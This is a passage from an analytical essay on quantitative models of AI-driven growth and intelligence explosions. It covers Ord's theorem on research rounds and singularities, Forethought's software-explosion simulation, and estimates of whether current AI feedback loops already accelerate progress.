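Governments could limit large training runs or forbid AI to do certain jobs without supervision. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold worldwide for decades, because the economic and military rewards for breaking them would be large. They expect something closer to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without preventing it. They cite as precedent England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers defeated the ban, and England repealed it in the 1840s.

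The English law was meant to keep a technology from foreigners while domestic industry used it freely, so it is a weak guide to whether governments can restrain a technology within their own borders. Erdil and Besiroglu's stronger point is that better algorithms and cheaper chips make a given AI system easier to build in secret. But this matters more for the software loop than for the economic one, which needs new data centres and power supplies that no company can hide. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Such restrictions might slow the hardware and economic loops while software research continued on existing chips.

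Companies could also keep people in charge of important decisions because they do not trust AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu think this would quite plausibly block explosive growth if people kept a quarter of tasks and σ were about a third. Output could then rise at most eightfold, even with unlimited AI labour on the other tasks. They regard both values as pessimistic and again think the objection is unlikely to be decisive.

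Several of the objections could be true together, and a low σ would strengthen more than one of them. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

### Why the larger loops are slower

The threshold conditions don't include construction time, so a strong loop can still take years to complete. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect those loops to be slower than the software loop.

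A company can install better software on all its existing chips at once, but a better chip design helps only after manufacturers make the new chips and customers install them. If a new design doubles performance and a company replaces a fifth of its chips each year, its total compute rises by 20 per cent in the first year and takes five years to double. The delay is shorter when the number of chips is growing quickly. If the number grows 3.3-fold in a year, at least 70 per cent of the chips in use at the end of that year are less than a year old.

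Turning more money into compute also takes time. Companies have to build data centres and connect them to power, and chipmakers may have to build new factories first. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that delays of a few years reduce the growth rate in their model only slightly. They think physical capital would not prevent explosive growth if its stock could expand by 30 per cent a year. China's economy has grown by about 10 per cent a year for long periods and by about 15 per cent in its best years, which is half the required rate. They argue that AI could help with the building. But China was largely catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, which the world as a whole could not do.

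Investors can speed up the economic loop by paying for chips before AI earns the money to cover them, but only while AI spending is a small enough part of the economy. If it started at 1 per cent of output and doubled every year while the economy grew by 3 per cent, it would exceed the whole economy in about seven years. Well before then, further growth in spending would depend on AI raising output across ordinary businesses. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

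## Does the time each research round takes rule out a singularity?

Chip factories and data centres take years to build, but improving AI software takes time too. Researchers have to test an idea and train a model with it before that model can help find the next idea. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Toby Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. He argues that AI progress can reach a finite-time singularity only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. Most growth models leave out the generation time by assuming that every improvement takes effect instantly.

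### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Ord begins with continuous equations, which allow more kinds of growth than the power law does. Suppose dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time A needs to pass every finite level:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

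A singularity exists if this integral is finite. For the power law, the integral is finite whenever p is above one, so every power law that grows faster than exponentially has a singularity.

Other functions can make A grow faster than exponentially without a singularity. Ord's earlier example, A log A, makes A grow as an exponential of an exponential. With natural logarithms, the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit. A therefore eventually passes any given level but remains finite at every date.

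Growth of this kind squares A at regular intervals. If the interval is a year and A starts at 10, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four. Each year contains twice as many doublings as the year before, so each doubling takes half as long on average. The doubling time falls towards zero, but the doublings within each year still take a full year in total.

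| dA/dt | How A grows | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| A | exponential | no |
| A log A | exponential of an exponential | no |
| A log A log(log A) | three nested exponentials | no |
| A (log A)² | exponential of 1/(t* − t) | yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | yes |
| e^A | logarithm of 1/(t* − t) | yes |

The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same boundary using algebra software. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that each further nested logarithm adds another layer of exponentials without producing a singularity, but raising the last logarithm to any power above 1 does produce a singularity.

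Singularities also differ in how much of the growth comes at the end. In the bottom row, A is only about 14 when a millionth of a time unit remains before the singularity. In the row for A (log A)², A grows faster than any hyperbola, but less of the growth comes in the final moment.

Ord suggests that total progress could be proportional to A log A if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another. He accepts that this is a narrow case, which crowding or increasing difficulty could easily prevent. If difficulty reduced the exponent on A from 1 to 0.9, for example, the growth rate would peak when A reached about 22,000 and then fall.

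A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence of a coming singularity. Ord imagines an AI measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than any exponential, but the measure would still be finite at every date. Under the power law, the inverse of the growth rate falls by the same amount every month. In Ord's example it fell from 10 to 5 between the first two months, so an analyst who assumed a power law would have expected a singularity one month later.

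### Progress in rounds

Real feedback loops add their gains in steps. If n counts the rounds, the equation becomes

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

If every round takes the same time, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so no function f, however steep, can produce a singularity.

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, then in continuous time A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If each round instead takes one unit of time and adds A² to A, A is only 2 at t = 1. It then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and reaches about 10^52 after eight rounds. Rounds of fixed length rule out the singularity, but A can still grow far beyond anything a real system could achieve.

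The same reasoning applies if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, such as a week. Releasing models more often would not change the conclusion either. A company that started a three-month training run every week would eventually have a new model every week, but each discovery would still take at least three months to reach the AI researchers who build on it. Ord describes this case with a delayed equation, dA/dt = f(A at time t − T), where T is the delay. If T is fixed at three months, the growth rate of A over the next three months depends only on levels that A has already reached. Those levels are finite, so A stays finite over that period, and the same argument applies to each three-month period after it.

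### Ord's theorem

If the length of the rounds can change, a singularity becomes possible again. Let T(n) be the time the nth round takes and G(n) the amount it adds to A. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if

- the times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … have a finite sum, and
- the gains G(1) + G(2) + G(3) + … add up to infinity.

He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

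If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make A infinite. If the gains do not add up to infinity, A never passes some finite level. If the times have a finite sum t* and the gains add up to infinity, then for any level you choose, some round takes A past it before t*.

A singularity requires both conditions. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. The first loop never reaches a singularity, despite its enormous gains, because the sum of 1/n has no limit and so neither does the total time. The second loop does reach one, because the sum of 1/n^1.01 is finite and its small gains still add up without limit.

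But the theorem classifies these loops by their behavior at infinity, which can be very different from their behavior over any period people care about. If A starts at one, the first loop raises it to a 620-digit number in 25 months. The second loop takes about 100 years to reach its singularity, and one day before that, A has risen by only about 1,050. The second loop's rounds also become physically impossible long before the singularity. Halfway there, each round takes about 10^-23 seconds, much less than light needs to cross an atom.

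### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a more natural way for rounds to shrink. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do all the research needed to make computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total is

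2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Both of Ord's conditions hold, and there is a singularity after four years.

The original model, from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, has no separate rounds. It follows the size of the computer science community, c, counting both people and machines and starting at one, and the computing power that a dollar buys, x. If R is annual spending on AI researchers, then

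dc/dt = Rx

(dx/dt)/x = 0.173c

The constant 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years when c is 1, which Solomonoff thought was the actual rate at the time. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and the singularity comes after 4.6 years. It comes after 11.1 years when R is 0.1 and after 21.5 years when R is 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long.

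Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He thought the weak point of his equations was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Earlier price drops had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He claimed only that the research community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within those 11 years.

A speed-up slower than exponential can still produce a singularity. In an early version of the equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If that power grows as the square of knowledge, the result is a singularity. If it grows only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. The difference surprised Moravec, who had expected both cases to be tame.

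Ord explains the result by adding up the lengths of the rounds. If the nth generation of computers works n² times as fast as the first, the rounds last 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If it works only n times as fast, the rounds last 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and so on, and the total grows without limit. The boundary between a finite and an infinite total lies just above n × log n × log(log n) × …, the same chain of logarithms as in the continuous equations.

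All these totals depend on faster computers speeding up every part of a round. Suppose each round in the two-year, one-year, six-month series also needs one month of factory work that faster computers cannot shorten. After four years, the date of the original singularity, computers have doubled in speed only three times. After five years they have doubled 12 times, and after six years 24 times, so they are about 17 million times as fast as at the start. With the fixed month, growth becomes exponential, with a doubling time of about a month, and there is no singularity.

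### How short could a round become?

Different parts of AI research have very different generation times. Ord says that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest features on today's chips, could take decades. Improving pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, takes months. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds.

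The fastest loops are probably the ones that run out of improvements soonest. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its scaffold still depends on the same underlying model, and Ord thinks the gains are very unlikely to continue indefinitely. Growth spurts in the graph models end similarly, when progress in one part of AI gets far ahead of the rest. The loops that take months would also have to speed up for an acceleration to continue.

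Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important of the slow steps, because a run can now take three months or more. In their 17-month scenario, the third doubling of software quality already takes less time than that, at 2.6 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. At the ninth's pace, software quality would double six times during a three-month run. To keep up that pace, runs would have to become much shorter or each bring a much larger gain.

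Better training methods could shorten training runs. Cutting a three-month run to one week on the same hardware requires a 13-fold gain in efficiency. Chan and colleagues estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, so this would take about 17 months if companies used every gain to shorten runs. The models would then be no more capable than before, because gains used to train more capable models can't also shorten runs.

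Companies could also skip the long runs for a while by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining. Chan and colleagues mention this option but say that it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers. These figures would show whether rounds are getting shorter, but not how short they can eventually become.

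Hardware rounds would be much harder to shorten. Ord expects that AI could cut most generation times by a substantial factor, but that each would eventually reach a minimum. He seems right about the minimum, because training a model and running a test both take some time. We don't know how long that minimum is, and for a forecast of the next few years, whether it is an hour or a month matters far more than whether it is an hour or zero.

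### Four phases of an explosion

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the pace they set.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. AI approaches some upper limit, and progress levels off.

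In this sequence each round multiplies A by the same factor, so the acceleration in the second phase comes entirely from shorter rounds. If each round instead added the same amount to A, A would grow linearly in the third phase.

Suppose that each round doubles A, the first round takes six months, and each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With no minimum time per round, the singularity comes after 60 months. If no round can take less than a month, the minimum takes effect after 17 rounds, or 50 months. The two paths are identical until then, so we cannot tell from measurements of A which one AI is on. By month 60, A on the path with the minimum has doubled 27 times, to 134 million times its starting level, and is doubling every month.

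The sequence relies on two assumptions that Ord finds plausible but does not test against data. Capability could reach a limit before rounds reach their minimum length, in which case the third phase would never occur. The gain from each round could also grow as AI researchers become more capable, and progress would then keep accelerating even after rounds stopped getting shorter.

### When the measure becomes infinite

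The shape of a growth curve also depends on the scale, as it does for chess ratings. If A grows as e^(t²), for example, it grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm grows only as t², which is slower than exponential.

Unlike acceleration, a singularity does not depend on whether progress is measured by A or log A, because if A becomes infinite at a certain date, so does log A. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does, so a singularity in one is always a singularity in the other. He sees this as a reason to worry less about the choice between a measure and its logarithm. But researchers cannot observe a singularity, because it depends on behaviour at levels AI has not reached. What they can observe is acceleration, and they still need to choose a scale to say whether progress is speeding up.

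When two measures of the same progress are not similar, one can have a singularity and the other not. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and this rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its success rate rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent. But the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. This second curve is an exact hyperbola, although all that happens at its singularity is that the system stops making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

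Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning one that disappears under a different way of measuring. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing escapes, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The singularity at the black hole's centre remains in any coordinates.

METR's time horizon has the same weakness. Ord argues that a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's tests, however long the task. But METR defines the horizon by a 50 per cent success rate, so the system would need to succeed only at least half the time on tasks of any length. Either way, it could still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work, and another system could solve much harder problems with less compute. METR's current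 tasks also cannot measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

Software efficiency could be similarly misleading. Ord notes that even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce good results in areas where nobody can automatically check the answers. If so, a singularity in efficiency would still leave AI worse than people at some kinds of work.

### When rounds are short

A continuous equation can describe some feedback loops well enough even though they grow in separate rounds. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, for example, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel that distance. A continuous equation could also work for AI research if each round were short compared with the months or years that a forecast covers.

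We can check this with Chan and colleagues' 17-month scenario. The next table uses their exponents and initial pace, but the pace changes only at the start of each round, when a new model becomes available. The target is a 370-fold improvement, which is roughly the level at which progress in the continuous model is ten times as fast as today.

| Length of each round | Improvement in software after a year | Time until software is 370 times as good |
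|---|---|---|
| None (continuous) | 13-fold | 17 months |
| One week | 11-fold | 18 months |
| One month | 8-fold | 21 months |
| Three months | 5-fold | 27 months |

The delay is about four rounds when each round takes a week or a month. If AI could build on its own discoveries within a week, ignoring the length of rounds would hardly change the forecast. With three-month rounds, the delay is ten months, and ignoring it would be a large error in a 17-month forecast.

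None of the paths with research rounds has a singularity, but that gives little reassurance. With monthly rounds, software becomes 370 times as good after 21 months and would be about 35 million times as good six months later. Progress would depend on whether gains of that size are possible long before any singularity mattered.

These calculations also allow the gain from a single round to grow without limit. The last of those monthly rounds improves software more than 30-fold. If the gain per round were limited, the length of the rounds would matter much more. For example, if no round could more than double software quality, three-month rounds would limit progress to 1.5 times today's rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. The limit would be 4.5 times today's rate with monthly rounds and about 20 times with weekly rounds.

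Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year, along with many of the dangers of an explosion. With at most one doubling per round, progress that fast would require rounds of about two weeks or less.

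## How fast and how far do simulations say progress would go?

To forecast a whole intelligence explosion, a modeller has to estimate how fast progress is at first, whether it accelerates, and where it stops. Davidson and Houlden combine all three estimates in a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

The simulation starts when AI takes over all the research at an AI company. Forethought supposes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Compute stays fixed from then on. The results depend mainly on three uncertain inputs:

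- the initial speed-up, which is how many times faster software improves just after automation than it did between 2020 and 2024 (from 2 to 32, median 8);
- the returns to research, r, at that moment (from 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2);
- the distance to the limits of software, measured in years of AI progress at the recent pace (from 6 to 16, median 11).

Research effort in the model is a Cobb–Douglas product of labour and compute, with exponent α on labour. With compute fixed, doubling AI labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λα), and the median for λα is 0.3. Because r is λα/β, it already accounts for fixed compute and can be compared directly with 1.

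### Running the rule by hand

With λα in place of λ, Jones's law makes each doubling of A take 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. Since β equals λα/r, the rule becomes

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(λα(1/r − 1))

The simulation repeatedly doubles software, adds the current doubling time to the clock, uses the rule to get the next doubling time, and subtracts a constant from r. The constant is just large enough for r to reach zero at the limit.

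Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers. An eightfold speed-up shortens this to 11.4 days. Forethought also assumes that software supplied half of recent AI progress, so 11 years of overall progress equals 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings at three months each. Each doubling therefore lowers r by 1.2/88, or about 0.014.

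With r at 1.2, the multiplier is 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, and the second doubling takes 11.0 days. r has then fallen to 1.186 and the multiplier is 0.968, so the third doubling takes 10.7 days. Repeating this calculation gives the following path.

| Doublings completed | Days since automation | r | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days |
| 1 | 11 | 1.19 | 11.0 days |
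| 2 | 22 | 1.17 | 10.7 days |
| 3 | 33 | 1.16 | 10.3 days |
| 15 | 144 | 1.00 | 8.6 days |
| 30 | 287 | 0.79 | 12.3 days |
| 40 | 458 | 0.65 | 26.8 days |

Progress accelerates for 15 doublings, from 8 to almost 11 times the recent pace, and then slows because r has fallen below one. The first year contains about 35 doublings, equal to 4.4 years of AI progress at the recent pace. On this path, the limit slows progress long before software gets close to it. After about 2.4 years, software is improving more slowly than it did before automation, with only 49 of the 88 doublings complete.

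### Where the inputs come from

Five AI researchers guessed that automation on this scale would speed up AI progress by between 2 and 20 times. Their average corresponds to software improving about 10 times as fast. When they estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and better small experiments, the total came to 28 times. The model's equation gives about 15, the product of 30^0.5 for thinking 30 times as fast and 30^0.3 for having 30 times as many researchers. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easiest improvements.

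Forethought starts with an r of 1.4, the estimate for computer vision, and raises it to 3 after adjusting for capability, post-training and fixed compute for experiments, as in its earlier report. It then lowers r to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy improvements on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 to allow for software progress before full automation. Most of these adjustments are judgements. If Forethought had stopped at 1.7, the first year would contain 8.4 years of progress instead of 4.4.

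### What kind of ceiling?

Further research achieves nothing once software reaches its quality limit, so r must be zero there. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software quality, so r is half its starting value halfway through the doublings to the limit.

Forethought assumes that returns decline evenly, but accepts that this could be wrong in either direction. Returns might decline much earlier if large gains require experiments too big for the available hardware. Or they might not decline until software is within a factor of ten of its limit. In that case, with the other inputs at their medians, the first ten years' worth of progress would take just over ten months. The shape of the decline can therefore affect the results as much as the location of the limit does.

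Forethought estimates the limit of progress by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations while growing up and learning a profession. If training the first fully automated researchers takes 10^28 operations, matching the efficiency of human learning would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10,000. Allowing for uncertainty, the reduction is between a factor of 100 and a factor of 1 million.

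AI could also learn more efficiently than humans do. The brain receives little data for its size, and correcting that might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300. Freeing the learning algorithm from biological constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain, could improve it further. All the gains Forethought lists multiply to between 4 and 14 factors of ten, but it cuts the upper figure to 10 because some of them may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. Forethought counts each factor of ten as one year of progress because effective compute, the product of training compute and software efficiency, has grown about tenfold a year.

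This ceiling limits how capable a system one can train with a fixed amount of compute. A different ceiling limits how far one can reduce the compute needed to match an existing system. The second ceiling is probably closer, because nobody could train a human-level AI with the few operations that GPT-4 needs to produce one word. The largest efficiency gain in the historical data that Forethought cites is a factor of 100 in three years, for systems as good as GPT-2. That is far short of even the lowest estimate of the distance to the limit, but it measures a reduction in compute for the same capability, so it is weak evidence about how much capability could grow with compute held fixed.

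### Three years or ten years in one

Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges, with the following results.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Six years of progress would raise effective compute a millionfold. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Greenblatt guesses that the added compute might provide 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

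The next table shows the results under the same rule when one input at a time is set to each end of its range and the others stay at their medians. Each entry is the number of years of progress made in the fastest year.

| Input | Lowest value | Median | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2, 8, 32) | 1.3 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Returns to research, r (0.4, 1.2, 3.6) | 1.0 | 4.4 | 11 |
| Distance to the limit (6, 11, 16 years) | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
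| λα (0.15, 0.3, 0.6) | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The simulation results depend most on the returns to research (r), then on the initial speed-up. Three years of progress can happen in one year even if progress never accelerates after the initial speed-up. If r starts at exactly one and then falls, an eightfold initial speed-up still produces about three years' worth of progress before the pace slows too much.

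The distance to the limit matters little in the median case, but it determines the result when r is high. With r at 3.6, software reaches the limit within a year, so moving the limit from 11 to 16 years of progress away adds five years of progress to the result. At the fastest point in that run, software doubles every 19 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the time it takes to train and test a model.

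Forethought tested a variant in which companies use some of their gains to shorten training runs. The chance of ten years' progress in one year was 19 per cent, compared with 17 per cent without this change. But the variant lets training runs shrink indefinitely, so it doesn't test Ord's point that each round of research has a minimum length.

In another variant, AI's contribution builds up over five years before full automation, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. The rise is probably because Forethought also raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limit to 14 years of progress to reflect the earlier starting point, not because of the gradual start itself.

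### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson had already modelled the years before full automation in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). The report's Full Takeoff Model includes growing investment in compute and research on hardware as well as software. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website where users can enter their own inputs.

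Davidson's model measures AI progress by effective compute. He divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from doing 20 per cent of them to doing all of them. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks and adds to research effort. That effort improves software at a rate given by a law of motion like Jones's, and better software raises effective compute again.

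The speed of the transition depends on how much more effective compute 100 per cent automation requires than 20 per cent, and on how fast effective compute grows. If full automation required 10,000 times as much, for example, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the transition would take four years without feedback. Automated research and rising investment would shorten it.

Davidson estimated the compute needed for full automation by comparison with the human brain, and his chosen inputs put artificial general intelligence in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE* uses a similar approach but adds costs for expanding compute and other capital quickly, and its median inputs give 2034. Neither Davidson nor *GATE* claims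 to model progress after full automation well.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, also models the period before full automation, but it divides research skill into coding and research taste. Coding skill determines how quickly a company can carry out experiments. Research taste is the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results.

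The model has three stages. It first extrapolates METR's time horizon, adjusted for changes in compute, labour and automation, to predict when AI will do all of a company's coding. It then predicts when AI's research taste will match that of the best human researcher. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and progress eventually levels off at the limits of intelligence. Further gains in coding help less and less because compute for experiments becomes scarce, so a fast explosion usually requires research taste to improve quickly.

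Suppose compute is fixed and a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency makes research m per cent more productive through better taste. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(m−β). Each doubling of research productivity takes b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The median inputs are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which makes b about 1.2. Each doubling therefore takes 20 per cent longer than the last, so better research taste alone does not sustain an acceleration. The ratio m/β, which has the same role as r, is 0.79. The AI Futures Project's earlier *AI 2027* model used values between 1.56 and 2.77. The project attributes most of the difference to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures.

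The uncertainty is wide enough that taste alone produces an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations. In Forethought's ranges, r has about a 60 per cent chance of starting above one. If r is set to 0.79 in Forethought's rule and the other inputs are unchanged, progress in the fastest year falls from 4.4 years' worth to about two.

Compute keeps growing in the AI Futures Model, so AI can become superintelligent even if better taste is not enough to accelerate progress. The project defines superintelligence as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. With the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, the chance of reaching superintelligence is 26 per cent within a year of automated coding and 43 per cent within three years. His own forecasts are higher, at 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the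 model leaves out automated hardware research and wider economic automation, and because AI companies could shift to research that needs less compute.

The 2026 updates mostly moved the starting date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August the project reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again.

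### The three models compared

| | Davidson, 2023 | Forethought, 2025 | AI Futures Project, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional form | Jones's law with many research tasks, automated gradually | Jones's law, with r falling at each doubling | Separate coding and research taste, with software getting harder to improve |
| Compute | Grows with investment and hardware research | Fixed after full automation | Grows, but not through automated hardware research |
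| Source of r | Past returns to research | Computer vision data and five adjustments | AI's past progress through the human range, and how quickly ideas get harder to find |
| Ceiling | Not designed for progress long after full automation | 6 to 16 years of progress | Limits of intelligence |
| Predicted shape | Gradual automation that speeds up as AI does more research | A jump, usually some acceleration, then a slowdown | Anything from superintelligence within months to a fizzle that needs more compute |

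The models' estimates of the returns to research differ partly because they measure different things. Forethought converts every improvement into an equivalent number of extra researchers, while the AI Futures Project tries to measure better judgement directly. No experiment has tested either method for AI systems more capable than people.

### Does the simulation give false precision?

Some readers of Forethought's paper objected that its formal presentation made the forecast look better supported than it was. Random sampling turns ranges into percentages that look exact, but several of the ranges are guesses. For example, the paper estimates that the brain's learning algorithm could be improved 3-fold to 30-fold, and critics asked why the upper figure should not be 300 or 3 million.

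Forethought calls the simulation a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. Writing the assumptions down lets other people change them, which is a good reason to have a model but doesn't justify the percentages. Rounding 18 per cent to 20 doesn't correct the error if the ranges are too narrow.

Even a detailed simulation can depend heavily on one uncertain input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one input to the AI Futures Model can move its predicted date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That input determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and the note's author doubts that anyone can measure it well.

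The equations themselves can also be wrong. When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model, the predicted date for superhuman coding with median inputs moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of the speed-up from AI before superhuman coding. The old model implicitly assumed that software did not get harder to improve, and it contained a programming error. Randomly sampling the old model's inputs would not have revealed either mistake.

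Forethought's forecast of at least three years of progress in one year holds under large changes to the limit and to λα. It fails if the initial speed-up is only twofold, or if r is as low as the AI Futures Project's median and the speed-up is no more than eightfold. The claim that ten years of progress in one year is unlikely is less robust, because a median r of 1.7 or a later decline in returns would make such rapid progress much more likely.

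Forethought also concludes that progress won't be 30 times as fast over a whole year without a major paradigm shift. Its simulation could not have produced any other answer, because a year at that speed would bring 30 years of progress at the normal pace, and the simulation's limit is never more than 16 years of such progress away.

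## Is AI progress already accelerating on its own?

Forethought's simulation starts when AI takes over all the research at a company. No company has reached that point, but AI systems already do enough research to create some feedback. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether this feedback could keep AI progress accelerating without more people or more chips. They concluded that it probably could not yet, but was getting stronger.

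### The 15 per cent threshold

Their test takes the core loop from the graph of elasticities and splits it into three links. Progress accelerates if

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per log unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research, r, is estimated from growth rates. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has also tripled each year. On that assumption, r is one, because efficiency and effort have grown at the same rate.

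For the last link, they compared models' ECI scores with their training compute. The score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or 4.5 points for each doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as extra compute.

There is almost no direct evidence on the middle link. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for AI progress to accelerate on its own. Each additional ECI point would therefore have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 per cent.

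To see how close reality comes, Cunningham and colleagues went back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had found no clear gain from using AI in software engineering, and one had found that it slowed programmers down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

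ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent per point. To meet the condition, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

At 9 per cent per point, the three links multiply to 0.56, so each doubling of software efficiency leads, through better AI, to just over half of another doubling. This would be a strong loop, but progress would still fade if the number of people and chips stopped growing.

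### How good is the fourfold figure?

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also doubts the figure in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

Even an accurate figure for engineers' productivity gains would overstate the gain in research effort, because research effort also depends on compute for experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI estimate, making everyone four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is only 3 per cent per ECI point.

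Estimates of this conversion vary widely. Anthropic estimated that AI would double the overall pace of progress only if it made staff roughly forty times as productive, about ten times the gain it had observed. The Redwood post is very sceptical of this, and guesses that having staff work about five times as fast would be enough.

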